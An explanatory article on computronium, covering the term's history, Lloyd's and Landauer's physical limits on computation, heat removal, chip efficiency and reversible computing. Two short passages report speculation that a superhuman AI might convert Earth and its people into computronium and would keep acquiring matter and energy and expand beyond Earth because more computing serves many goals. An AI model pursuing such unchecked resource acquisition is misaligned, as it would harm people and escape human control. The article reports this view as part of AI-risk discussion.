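# Computronium, and the energy and matter that very large AI computers would need

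## What is computronium?

Computronium is a hypothetical material whose structure makes it as good a computer as possible. Rock and seawater do no useful calculation, and even a silicon chip is far from this limit, because it uses a huge number of atoms for each bit and much of its mass is only support and wiring. Physicists, science-fiction writers and researchers on AI risk use the word for somewhat different things. They mostly use it as the best case when estimating how much computing a planet could do, or how much energy a planet-sized computer would need, since such estimates have to assume something about how well the matter computes.

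### The word and the machine

The name blends "computer" with "neutronium", a term for the very dense matter of neutron stars, according to Wiktionary's *computronium* entry. The earliest use listed there is from Ivan Amato's feature *Computronium*, published in Science News on 17 February 1990. Tommaso Toffoli, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Amato that he thought of a machine called CAM-8 as computronium, an "element" that could mimic every other element and particle.

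Many accounts date the word to 1991 instead. In August of that year Amato wrote a second article, "Speculating in Precious Computronium", for the journal *Science*. Chen (2021), in the newsletter of the American Physical Society, reports that Toffoli and the physicist Norman Margolus coined the phrase "programmable matter" for the same machine, also in 1991. But the Science News feature appeared eighteen months before the *Science* article. It also predates the working hardware, so in early 1990 Toffoli was using the word "computronium" for a design. Toffoli (2020), in *Curriculum Vitae*, dates the functional design of CAM-8 to 1987–88, the start of a three-year contract with the Pentagon's research agency to 1989, and the first operational units to 1992.

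CAM-8 was a machine that ran cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each holding a few bits, that all change by the same rule, which depends only on nearby cells. Physics is similar in that its laws are the same everywhere and influences pass from one place to the next. Margolus (1993), in *CAM-8*, explained how the hardware exploited this structure. Ordinary memory chips held the grid. The machine shifted whole layers of bits across it, each layer in its own direction, much as particles stream through a gas. It then looked up the bits that had landed in each cell, up to 16 of them, in a table and wrote back the result. Users could simulate different physics by changing the shifts and the table. CAM-8 simulated a fluid shedding vortices behind a flat plate, for example, and convection between a hot plate and a cold one. The prototype contained about as much hardware as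 a cheap workstation of the time. On grids with one bit per cell, it updated about 3 billion cells a second, and Margolus rated its speed on such simulations as comparable to the best figures for any supercomputer.

The "element" in the 1990 article could imitate other things well, but Toffoli did not claim that it was the best possible computer. Margolus made that claim in a 1992 book chapter, which Wiktionary quotes. He compared building ever smaller computers to a refining process that concentrates the computing power already present in the laws of physics, and asked whether anyone could reach "100% pure 'Computronium'".

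Margolus described computronium most fully six years later, in *Crystalline Computation* (1998). He wrote that the most powerful general-purpose computers of the distant future would be "macroscopic crystalline arrays of identical invertible computing elements". He wanted a crystal because signals have a finite speed, so parts of a calculation that exchange data often must sit close together, and a regular lattice suits that. The elements would be identical because that makes them easier to design, build, control and test, and any irregularity that a task requires can go into the program.

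An example of an invertible step uses a chessboard with a 0 or a 1 on every square. The black squares stay fixed, and each white square flips if exactly two of its four neighbours hold a 1. Repeating the step returns the board to its earlier state, because the black squares have not changed and so the same white squares flip back. A machine that works only by such steps never discards information, so it can in principle avoid heat that an ordinary computer has to release. This matters a lot for a solid block of computing elements, where heat arises throughout the volume but can leave only through the surface. Margolus reckoned that a small chunk with elements the size of molecules would have more memory and processing power than all the computers of 1998 combined.

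Futurists took the word from him. In November 1998 a reader of an internet mailing list asked Eugene Leitl whether he had coined it, and Leitl (1998) replied by copying out the passage on crystalline arrays. Then Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small research group concerned with the safety of future AI, put it in a glossary. Computronium, wrote Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, is matter transformed into "an optimized, maximally efficient computer". What qualifies, he added, depends on the technology one assumes. A mechanical computer with sliding molecular rods was probably too primitive for him, since each working part would take hundreds or thousands of atoms. A three-dimensional cellular automaton that gave every atom a computational role was closer to the mark, perhaps with quantum-computing elements. (Margolus had doubted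 that quantum computers would ever be worth the trouble for general-purpose work.)

By 2007 the word had reached political magazines. Bailey (2007) reported for *Reason* from a conference the institute had organised. In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, he wondered whether a superhuman AI might turn the whole Earth, including its people, into computronium.

### Three meanings

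The word has come to have three meanings. Toffoli meant programmable matter, a substance that can imitate other substances. Margolus, in his "100% pure" question, meant the best computer that physics allows for a given amount of matter. The third, more practical meaning is the best computer that someone could build with a given technology. Yudkowsky's definitions combine the last two. In his glossary, the standard varied with the technology. When he reworded the entry in a December 2001 mailing-list post, he kept the sentence that let the standard vary but set it at "the maximum physically achievable efficiency".

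The imitation meaning has since developed separately. Chen reports that "programmable matter" now usually refers to materials that change their shape, stiffness or electrical properties when triggered. One example is a sheet developed at MIT that folded itself into a tiny robot, carried loads and dissolved in acetone. This meaning has no bearing on how much energy a giant computer would need.

Computronium can also mean matter that computes at the limit set by physics, or an engineering design that could be built. The physical limit holds for every machine, but a machine close to it may not be possible. An engineering design specifies a mass, a power supply and a cooling system, though a better design may soon replace it. Arguments about what an advanced AI would need, and where it would have to go to get it, depend on the buildable kind of computronium, with the physical limit as an upper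 bound. They don't require perfection, because a planet covered in mediocre processors would also need power and have to shed heat, while doing less computing.

In *Consciousness as a State of Matter*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2015) defines computronium less strictly than any of these, as "the most general substance that can process information as a computer". He asked what physical properties such a substance must have. It needs states that last. An engraving in a gold ring survives for years, while one in the surface of a pond is gone within a second. It must also be easy to write to, unlike gold. Its next state must depend in a complicated way on its present one, so its atoms must be less ordered than those of a rigid solid and more ordered than those of a liquid or gas. The individual parts can be simple, because any device that performs a few basic logic steps can run every program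 that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.

By this test, the processor in a phone is already computronium, so the definition is too broad for estimating a best case. Tegmark uses a more useful unit of performance, elementary logical operations per second, where an operation is a single step such as flipping a bit. Computer makers usually quote floating-point operations, meaning arithmetic on numbers with many digits. Each of those takes many elementary steps, so comparing a physical limit with a supercomputer's advertised speed requires converting between the two units.

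### Gildert's objection

In *Why "Computronium" is really "Unobtanium"* (2011), the physicist Suzanne Gildert denied that computers can be put in a single order from worse to better, as any talk of a "best" computer assumes. An arrangement of matter that is better for one task can be worse for another. For example, if a game's pixels each depend only on their own previous value, a chip with a thousand small cores can give every pixel a core and update them all at once. But if the task is to find the hundredth value of a sequence in which each number follows from the one before by the rule z → z² + 3z + 1, no step can begin until the previous one has finished, so one core works while the other 999 are idle.

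Gildert considered two possible solutions. Matter might rearrange itself to suit each task, but it would need a program to do so, and running that program would take time away from the task. Whoever wrote the program would also have to know in advance what problems were coming. The other solution is universality, the fact that one machine can run any program. But a universal machine isn't necessarily fast, which Gildert illustrated with the example of doing the weekly accounts on an abacus. She also argued more generally that matter is most efficient at doing what it would do anyway, and that making it do something else adds overhead. A single helium atom "computes" its own energy levels, while simulating it may take tens of grams of silicon.

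CAM-8 supports her point. It was superb at one family of problems, but by Margolus's own account it had less impact than its builders had hoped, partly because researchers moved to methods that used the floating-point hardware of conventional machines. They preferred supercomputers because these came with familiar software, even though he rated them a thousand times less cost-effective.

Readers of the blog Futurismic, which discussed her essay, were unimpressed. One answered that the word had always meant the densest computing system anyone can build, not matter in which every atom computes, and complained that she had left out reversible computing. Another called computronium a goal nobody will reach, and said present chips are still far from the best arrangement of the available minerals.

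These replies can be made stronger by specifying the task. Once the task, mass and power supply are fixed, we can again ask how well any arrangement could perform. Computronium is then a standard for a given task, and Gildert is right that no single substance meets the standard for all tasks. Her argument does not change the physical limits, because the bounds on operations per second and on the heat from each discarded bit apply to serial and parallel machines alike. She adds an overhead that any estimate must include, and warns that a thousand times more matter would not speed up a calculation whose steps must come one after another.

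### Power and heat

Gildert ended with a joke in which the heating in her flat fails. Her hot laptop, so wasteful as a word processor, is excellent at warming her legs, because the electricity it uses becomes heat.

Energy is measured in joules, and lifting an apple by a metre takes about one. Power is the rate at which energy flows, and one watt is one joule per second. A laptop that draws 50 watts takes in 50 joules every second, and that energy cannot disappear. An electric motor can store some of its energy by lifting a weight, but a computer stores almost none, because a finished calculation holds almost no more energy than an unfinished one. Instead, the current heats the circuits as it flows through their resistance. Nearly all of the 50 watts becomes waste heat, and a little leaves as light and radio waves. A computer that draws a gigawatt likewise gives off nearly a gigawatt of heat.

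If heat builds up in a machine, its temperature rises until it loses heat as fast as it gains it, or until something breaks. Temperature measures the random motion of a material's particles. Physicists measure it in kelvins, starting from absolute zero, and a warm room at 27 °C is about 300 K. On Earth, air and water carry heat away. In space, a machine has neither around it and can lose heat steadily only by emitting radiation, mostly infrared. A surface built to do this is called a radiator.

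The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that each square metre of an ideal black surface radiates:

P/A = σT⁴, with σ = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴

At 300 K this comes to about 460 watts per square metre. A one-megawatt computer in deep space, with its radiator at that temperature, therefore needs nearly 2,200 square metres of radiating surface, a little under a third of a football pitch. Because radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, doubling the temperature to 600 K makes each square metre radiate sixteen times as much and reduces the area needed to about 136 square metres, but ordinary silicon chips fail well below 600 K. Real radiators lose somewhat less heat than the formula gives, because no surface is perfectly black and warm surroundings send some radiation back.

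### A ladder of powers

Estimates of very large computers run over so many powers of ten that a few fixed points help.

| Source or user | Power | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain | about 20 W | |
| Humanity, all energy use | about 2 × 10¹³ W | a trillion times |
| Sunlight that Earth absorbs | about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W | 6,000 times |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | 3 billion times |

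The figure for humanity covers all fuel and electricity, for transport, heating and industry as well as computing. Eight billion human brains use about 1.6 × 10¹¹ watts, which is equivalent to less than one per cent of that figure. The figure for sunlight is based on the 1,361 watts that reach each square metre facing the Sun above the atmosphere. Multiplying this by the area of Earth's disc and subtracting the roughly 30 per cent that clouds, ice and air reflect gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. The Sun's total output in one second equals the energy humanity would use in 600,000 years at its present rate.

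An entry on the forum site GreaterWrong argues that an AI able to make computronium would have a reason to keep making it, as long as doing so did not interfere with its goal, because more computing power helps with a great many goals. More computing requires more energy, more material and more surface area to shed heat, and Earth catches very little of the Sun's light, so the entry concludes that such an AI would eventually expand beyond Earth.

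## How fast could a kilogram of matter compute?

How much energy and matter such an AI would need depends first on how much computing it could get from each kilogram. The usual upper limit comes from the physicist Seth Lloyd's 2000 paper, *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. Lloyd did not say how to build his "ultimate laptop", but asked what a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could do if it were limited only by the laws of physics.

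### The speed limit

A computer works by changing state, and a change is useful only if a measurement can tell the new state from the old one. Two quantum states are orthogonal if a measurement can always tell them apart. A system with one exact energy never reaches an orthogonal state. A state that changes is a combination of parts with different energies, and the parts with higher energy oscillate faster. The parts start in step, and the system reaches an orthogonal state when they have drifted so far out of step that they cancel.

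In 1998 Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved how soon this can happen. Let pₙ be the share of the state that has energy Eₙ, measured from the lowest energy the system can reach. The overlap between the state at time t and the starting state is

S(t) = Σ pₙ e^(−iEₙt/ħ)

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The states are orthogonal when S is zero, so its real and imaginary parts must both vanish. The real part is a sum of cosines, and for any x of zero or more, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Putting x = Eₙt/ħ and adding up the terms gives

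Re S ≥ 1 − (2E/πħ)t + (2/π) Im S

where E is the average energy. Setting both parts of S to zero leaves t ≥ πħ/2E. A system with average energy E can therefore make at most 2E/πħ such changes per second, or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule. This is the Margolus–Levitin bound. Earlier bounds used the spread in a system's energy instead of the average, and a system with little energy can still have a very large spread, so they did not rule out a fast computer that ran on almost nothing.

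A bit flipping back and forth between two states can reach the bound. For a long run through many different states, the best rate is half as high. Lloyd used the higher rate and counted the kilogram's whole mass as energy. E = mc² gives 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules, equivalent to about 21 megatons of TNT, and so

2E/πħ ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

Counting the whole mass is a big assumption, because E is measured from the lowest energy the system can reach. Ordinary matter is mostly protons and neutrons, and no known practical process turns them entirely into energy without an equal supply of antimatter. Lloyd set this restriction aside, arguing that a black hole could form and evaporate inside the computer, which would destroy the protons and neutrons. If they must remain intact, even a kilogram of hydrogen can release less than 1 per cent of its mass-energy by fusion, and the limit falls to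 about 5 × 10⁴⁸ operations per second.

Dividing the same energy among more processors does not raise the total number of changes they can make per second. If N logic gates share energy E equally, each has E/N and can make at most 2E/(πħN) changes per second. Together they can make at most 2E/(πħ), the same as a single gate with all the energy. A designer can still choose between a few fast gates and many slow ones. Gildert's sequence, in which each number depends on the one before, would run best on a few fast gates.

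### Bremermann's limit and Jordan's loophole

The mathematician Hans Bremermann had published a similar figure in 1962. His limit is mc²/h, where h is Planck's constant, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for a kilogram, a quarter of Lloyd's number. He assumed that a computer stores information in energy levels and took the uncertainty principle to mean that measuring an energy more precisely takes more time. Lloyd calls this reading of the principle a fallacy. A system's spread in energy instead limits how quickly it can reach an orthogonal state.

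Bremermann also treated quantum uncertainty as noise so that he could apply Claude Shannon's formula for how much information a noisy channel can carry. *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information* reports the objection that this uses a classical formula to get a supposedly quantum result. Deffner (2019), in *Quantum speed limits and the maximal rate of information production*, also calls the step unsound and rigorously derives a bound of the same kind. Bremermann's figure is close to Lloyd's, but this is weak evidence for Bremermann's argument, since almost any limit built from mc² and Planck's constant will be near mc²/h.

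The Margolus–Levitin theorem does not have these faults, but applying it to computers requires assuming that every logical operation brings the machine to an orthogonal state. Ordinary computers work this way, but *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan 2017) describes a quantum computer that does not. Its built-in clock, which keeps track of which gate comes next, starts as a wave spread over about as many steps as the program has gates. Idle steps at both ends ensure that no work is done before the start or left over at the finish. As the wave moves along, the gates act in the right order, while the machine's state at each moment still overlaps heavily with its state shortly before. The whole program passes through roughly three orthogonal states, however many gates it has, so the number of gates per second per joule has no upper limit.

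Energy alone is not enough to prove that Lloyd's limit applies to every possible computer, but Jordan did not conclude that computers could be infinitely fast. Their speed is probably still limited if one also assumes a limit on how densely bits can be packed, how fast signals travel or how strongly the parts interact. Nobody has shown that his scheme could withstand noise, either.

### Memory, plasma and errors

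Lloyd's memory limit comes from counting states. Three bits have eight possible settings, and in general a system with W distinguishable states can store log₂ W bits. Entropy measures the same count, S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so a machine's maximum memory in bits is its maximum entropy divided by k ln 2.

For a fixed energy and volume, entropy is greatest when the energy is spread as evenly as possible over every available kind of motion, as in a hot gas. Lloyd estimated this maximum by treating the litre as full of light. With 9 × 10¹⁶ joules in the litre, the light has a temperature of 5.9 × 10⁸ K and can hold 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. Including other kinds of particle changes the estimate little, since ten thousand times as many kinds would give only ten times as much memory.

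Nearly all the energy of an intact atom is in its mass, where it adds nothing to the memory. Reaching 10³¹ bits would therefore mean turning the whole laptop into radiation and plasma about forty times hotter than the centre of the Sun. The pressure on the case would be about 3 × 10¹⁹ pascals, some 80 million times the pressure at the centre of the Earth. Lloyd compared the result to a thermonuclear explosion. Each part of the plasma would also have to be in exactly the state the program requires.

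His most serious doubt concerned errors. Even a computer made of Margolus's invertible steps releases heat when it corrects an error, because it has to get rid of the wrong bit. Lloyd supposed that the wrong bits leave as radiation at the temperature of the memory. The six faces of a one-litre cube have an area of 0.06 square metres, and at 5.9 × 10⁸ K they can emit about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits per second. At full speed the laptop can therefore tolerate only about one error in every 10¹⁰ operations. Even then it would radiate 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun, and would need an equal power supply. Every nanosecond it would use more than four times the energy equivalent of its own mass. Lloyd concluded that a real machine would have to run below the limit.

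He also considered compressing the kilogram into a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres. The speed would stay at 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, because it depends only on energy, but the memory would fall to 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, about 5 petabytes. The black hole would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after about 10³² operations. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, are pessimistic about programming a black hole. Over its life it performs far more operations than it has bits of memory, so even very rare errors would fill the memory, and correcting them appears to be physically intractable. Reading the answer from the escaping radiation may be just as hard.

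Lloyd's memory figures for the litre-sized laptop and the black hole are easy to confuse. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, cites him for an ultimate laptop that stores up to 10¹⁷ bits, which is close to his black-hole figure. The litre-sized laptop holds about 10¹⁴ times as much as the black hole, because the same energy has far more possible arrangements in a larger space.

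### Ordinary matter and current hardware

Lloyd also estimated how fast a kilogram of matter could compute if it stayed solid. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and small quantum computers in 2000 already stored a bit on a single nucleus. If every nucleus held one bit, and the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons flipped each bit 10¹⁵ times per second, the kilogram would perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. By the Margolus–Levitin bound, flipping a bit that fast takes about one electronvolt, roughly the energy of a chemical bond. Flipping it much faster would take enough energy to break the material apart.

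Reading this machine's memory through one channel at 10¹² bits per second would take about 300,000 years, so it would need an enormous number of channels. Heat is a bigger problem. At room temperature, discarding a bit releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each operation discarded one bit, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, about 240 times the sunlight that Earth absorbs. Even if only errors released heat, one error in 10¹⁰ operations would produce 3 gigawatts, as much as three large power stations.

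For comparison, the Vera Rubin NVL72 is a cabinet of 72 AI accelerators, chips specialised for the arithmetic that neural networks use. In 2026 its maker, NVIDIA, lists it at 2.5 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations per second with 4-bit numbers, or 2.9 × 10¹⁷ with 16-bit numbers. The cabinet weighs nearly two tons, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Details Vera Rubin AI Rack With 10x Performance-Per-Watt*. If it weighs 1,800 kilograms, it performs 1.4 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per second per kilogram, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations. A 4-bit operation takes perhaps a hundred elementary steps and a 16-bit one perhaps a thousand, so either way the hardware performs about 10¹⁷ elementary operations per second per kilogram. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but the other gaps in the table are much larger.

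| One kilogram of | Operations per second | Bits stored | Operations per bit per second | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's ultimate laptop | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 2 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10¹⁹ | Limit from physics; nobody knows how to control it |
| Ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus | about 10⁴⁰ | about 10²⁵ | 10¹⁵ | Rough estimate; no design |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | about 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10⁵ | In production |

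The first two rows differ because the ultimate laptop computes with all of its mass-energy, while solid matter computes with only about one part in fifty billion and the rest stays locked in its nuclei. Per kilogram, the NVIDIA cabinet is about 10²³ times slower than solid matter, for two reasons. It stores about 3 × 10¹³ times fewer bits per kilogram, because it uses so many atoms for each bit. It also performs about 3 × 10⁹ times fewer operations per stored bit, because most of its bits sit idle in memory chips until a processor uses them.

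### Which figure a forecast can use

Lloyd's limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second for a kilogram of matter is useful for showing that some computations are impossible, which is how Bremermann used his own limit. Chess has about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves, and a computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Lloyd's limit for the whole age of the Earth, would perform fewer than 10⁹³ operations. No conventional computer will therefore ever play chess by checking every sequence. But the limit is not evidence that anyone, or any AI, will build a machine that comes near it.

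The estimate for ordinary matter is also an upper limit. Lloyd thought the limits on memory might be easier to approach than the limits on speed, and he saw no physical reason why a computer could not store one bit per atom. A forecast about the distant future can reasonably use 10²⁵ bits per kilogram as an optimistic figure for memory, but it should not use 10⁴⁰ operations per second for speed, because that estimate includes no way to supply the power or remove the heat.

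A forecast of speed has to start from working hardware or a design that specifies its power and cooling. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows for 227 kilowatts of cooling per cabinet, or about 126 watts per kilogram. If engineers packed a million times as much computing into each kilogram without reducing the energy per operation, it would give off about 126 megawatts of heat.

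## How much energy does an operation have to cost?

Packing a million times as much computing into a kilogram would add no heat if each operation took a millionth of the energy. How far the energy per operation can fall depends on whether the operation discards information. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found in 1961 that discarding a bit releases at least a minimum amount of heat. Physicists know of no such minimum for steps that discard nothing. Present chips discard bits constantly and use thousands of times more energy than Landauer's minimum.

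### The Landauer limit

Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, so the bit's two possible states become one. But the laws that govern individual particles never merge two different states of the bit and its surroundings into one. The difference that the bit no longer holds must therefore survive in the surroundings, in the random motion of their atoms, where nobody can read it.

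The amount of heat follows from the entropy formula that Lloyd used for memory, S = k ln W. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has two possible states and an entropy of k ln 2. After the erasure it has one state and an entropy of zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, which gives

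Q ≥ kT ln 2

The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K and 9.6 × 10⁻²³ joules at 10 K. One joule is therefore enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits at 300 K, or 1.0 × 10²² at 10 K.

A box holding one gas molecule gives the same answer. A partition divides the box, and the molecule represents 0 when it is in the left half and 1 when it is in the right. We erase the bit by removing the partition and pushing a piston in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half. One molecule in a volume V exerts a pressure of kT/V, so halving the volume at constant temperature takes kT ln 2 of work, all of which leaves as heat.

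Landauer's limit applies to erasing a bit whose value the machine cannot predict. If the machine has a second copy of the bit, it can use that copy to turn the first back to 0 without merging two possible states into one.

### Testing the limit

For fifty years nobody could test this, because the heat was too small to measure. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, tested it without measuring heat. They made a one-bit memory from a fluorescent particle, 200 nanometres across, drifting in water. Every 10 milliseconds a camera located the particle, and a computer applied voltages that pushed it as if it sat in a landscape with two valleys 5 micrometres apart. Because the experimenters chose the landscape, they could calculate the work done on the particle from its path alone.

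To erase the bit, the researchers lowered the barrier between the valleys, tilted the landscape to the right, raised the barrier and removed the tilt. The particle ended up in the right-hand valley wherever it had started. In a control experiment, they left out the tilt, so the particle could end up in either valley and the number of possible states stayed at two.

A cycle of about 15 seconds took about 1.4 kT more work than the theoretical minimum, and the excess was inversely proportional to the cycle's length. Extrapolating to infinitely slow cycles gave 0.71 ± 0.03 kT for erasure, against a prediction of kT ln 2, or 0.693 kT. The control took 0.05 kT, against a prediction of zero. Some individual erasures took less work than the limit because of random kicks from the water, but the limit applies to the average.

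The control is the more informative half of the experiment because it links the energy required to the loss of a state rather than to pushing and pulling the particle. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, had also found that the heat levelled off at the Landauer limit in slow cycles, but erasure was incomplete in the first version of their experiment, so the result needed a correction. Neither group's apparatus was efficient. In Jun's experiment, the laser that lit the particle delivered roughly 10¹⁹ times as much energy per cycle as the erasure used.

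*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, describes an apparent exception. Experimenters stored a bit by placing a particle in either a wide or a narrow energy valley, and erased it using less than kT ln 2 of energy on average. The particle has more room in the wide valley, and this extra disorder offsets part of the disorder lost in erasing the bit. The saving disappears when the memory is used again, because storing the other value means squeezing the particle back into the narrow valley.

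Electronic memories have also come close to the limit. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) used a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconducting film. At 4.2 K, an alternating force pushed it back and forth between two resting places. Their equipment could not perform a true erasure, so they fitted a simulation to the measurements and simulated one. The simulated erasure used about five times the Landauer limit at 150,000 cycles per second, and they expect about ten times the limit at 250 million cycles per second.

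### The gap to today's chips

According to the training figures in NVIDIA's *DGX Vera Rubin NVL72*, each Rubin chip in the cabinet described above performs 3.5 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit floating-point operations per second. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* puts each chip's power draw at roughly 1.8 kilowatts. The chip therefore performs about 1.9 × 10¹³ operations per joule, so each operation uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. Counting the cabinet's full 227 kilowatts raises the energy per operation to 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules.

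Comparing this with the Landauer limit requires an assumption about how many bits one floating-point operation erases. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that even a chip designed for maximum efficiency would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors per 4-bit operation. The low figure is for a multiplier alone, with a tenth of its transistors switching at a time, and the high figure adds control circuits. If each switch erases one bit, the Landauer limit for the operation is between 9 × 10⁻²⁰ and 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. By this estimate, the Rubin chip uses between 6,000 and 600,000 times the limit.

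Other published estimates of the gap differ because they include different things. Jun and colleagues put the lowest switching energies of 2014 at about 1,000 kT, or 1,400 times the limit. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a design tool for low-energy circuits, puts the gap for ordinary switching at a factor of about a million. The size of the gap depends heavily on whether the estimate includes energy used in the wires. In the survey by Ho and colleagues, a 16-bit operation took about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while sending a single bit across a chip took 600 and fetching one from a memory chip took about 5,000.

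The assumption of one erasure per switch also reflects how present chips work. Two 4-bit numbers contain eight bits in total, so multiplying them and then discarding them destroys at most eight bits of information. A chip that erases hundreds of bits is discarding intermediate results that it could have cleared in another way.

### How much further can conventional chips go?

Nearly all chips use a transistor technology called CMOS, in which a charged wire stands for a 1 and an uncharged wire for a 0. Ho and colleagues estimated the best efficiency CMOS could reach by adding the energy lost in switching transistors to the energy lost in charging the wires between them.

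A transistor needs an energy barrier between its two states. A barrier of kT ln 2 is far too low, because random thermal motion would constantly carry the device over it. Ho and colleagues allow between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, or about 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit. The energy lost in a wire is proportional to its length and to the square of the voltage. Cutting the voltage from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would reduce the loss 49-fold, and smaller transistors would allow shorter wires. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but it would then carry only about four times as much current when "on" as when "off". The circuits needed to catch the resulting errors would probably use up the energy saved.

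The central estimate of the limit was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a typical error of a factor of five either way. It came from repeatedly picking random values from the plausible range for each quantity. The estimate was about 200 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's H100, the leading AI chip at the time, and is about 240 times Rubin's efficiency in 4-bit arithmetic. For 16-bit arithmetic, the estimated limit was 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, about 130 times Rubin's efficiency.

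Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports the historical pace. At 40 per cent a year, chips would reach the CMOS limit in about 15 years, in the early 2040s. Recent progress looks slower when chips are compared at the same numerical precision. The H100 (2022) performs 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule and Rubin about 2.2 × 10¹², a gain of about 12 per cent a year. Much of the recent improvement has come from using shorter numbers, and there is little room to go below 4 bits. At 12 per cent a year, chips would take more than 40 years to reach the limit.

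Ho and colleagues assumed that a chip loses nearly all the energy stored in its transistors and wires every time it switches. They therefore excluded chips that lose less of this energy, which could break their limit.

### Computing without erasing

An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. When the output is 0, any of three input pairs could have produced it, so the gate has discarded information. IEEE's *Reversible Computing* explains that a computation is reversible only if every output could have come from exactly one input.

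Toffoli, who later applied the word "computronium" to CAM-8, devised a gate that meets this condition and can still compute AND. It takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third if the first two are both 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits. The third bit ends up holding the AND of the other two if it starts at 0, or the opposite, called NAND, if it starts at 1. Engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates.

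But a circuit made of such gates keeps all its inputs and intermediate results. These fill the memory, and erasing them would release the heat that the gates had avoided. Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett solved this in 1973. Works in Progress' *Computers of the future* explains that his method runs the program forwards, copies the answer, and then runs the program backwards. The backward run clears the intermediate results without erasing them, because it undoes the steps that produced them. The copy remains, and making it is also reversible if the memory it goes into starts out blank.

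This doubles the number of steps and requires enough memory for the program's full history, which for a billion steps can mean a billion entries. Bennett later found a method that uses less memory but takes more steps. The computer runs the first half of the program and saves the state it reaches. It runs the second half from there, then runs the first half backwards to clear the saved state. This takes three half-length runs instead of two, but neither half needs to keep its history while the other runs. The computer can divide each half in the same way, and so on. A program of 2ⁿ steps then takes 3ⁿ steps and needs about n saved states. For a billion steps, n is 30, so the computer needs only about 30 saved states but takes nearly 200,000 times as many steps. A compromise is to stop after ten rounds of division, which requires a history of about a million entries and takes roughly a hundred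 times as many steps as the original program.

Reversible logic removes the minimum heat per step, but friction and electrical resistance remain, and reducing those means going slowly. Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025), in *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip*, explain the electrical version. Connecting a wire of capacitance C to a fixed supply of voltage V wastes ½CV² in the resistance of the circuit, and draining the wire wastes another ½CV². A supply whose voltage rises gradually over a time t pushes a current of only about CV/t through the resistance R. The heat is the current squared times R times t, or

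(RC/t) × CV²

so doubling the time halves the heat. When the supply voltage falls again, the charge flows back and is available for the next cycle. Engineers call circuits of this kind adiabatic.

A designer can make up for slow chips by using more of them. A hundred chips, each running at a hundredth of the speed, do the same total work as one fast chip. If each operation releases a hundredth of the heat, together they use a hundredth of the power. Quanta Magazine (2025) points out that this suits AI, which already divides its calculations among many processors, and that cool chips can sit closer together. But this takes a hundred times as much hardware, so a very large reversible computer would need less energy and more material than a conventional one.

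Some erasures are still unavoidable. Correcting errors releases heat, as in Lloyd's laptop, because errors are random and running the computation backward cannot clear the record of them. A computer that keeps taking in new data must also discard something once its memory is full. The energy needed depends on the number of errors and discarded results, so it can be far less than the energy of one erasure per step.

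John Norton, a philosopher of physics and one of the sceptics whom Jun and colleagues cite, has raised a deeper objection. Thermal jostling can push any molecular process backwards. By his calculation, giving a step 20 to 1 odds of finishing must release about 3 kT of heat, whether or not the step erases anything. If every gate needed its own push, reversible computing would release more heat than erasing does. The usual answer is that one large clock signal can drive millions of gates together, which spreads the heat among them. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) reports a 2012 experiment in which charge moved through a resistor without erasing information and released much less than kT ln 2. This supports the designers' position on the gates themselves, but it doesn't show how much energy the clock would lose.

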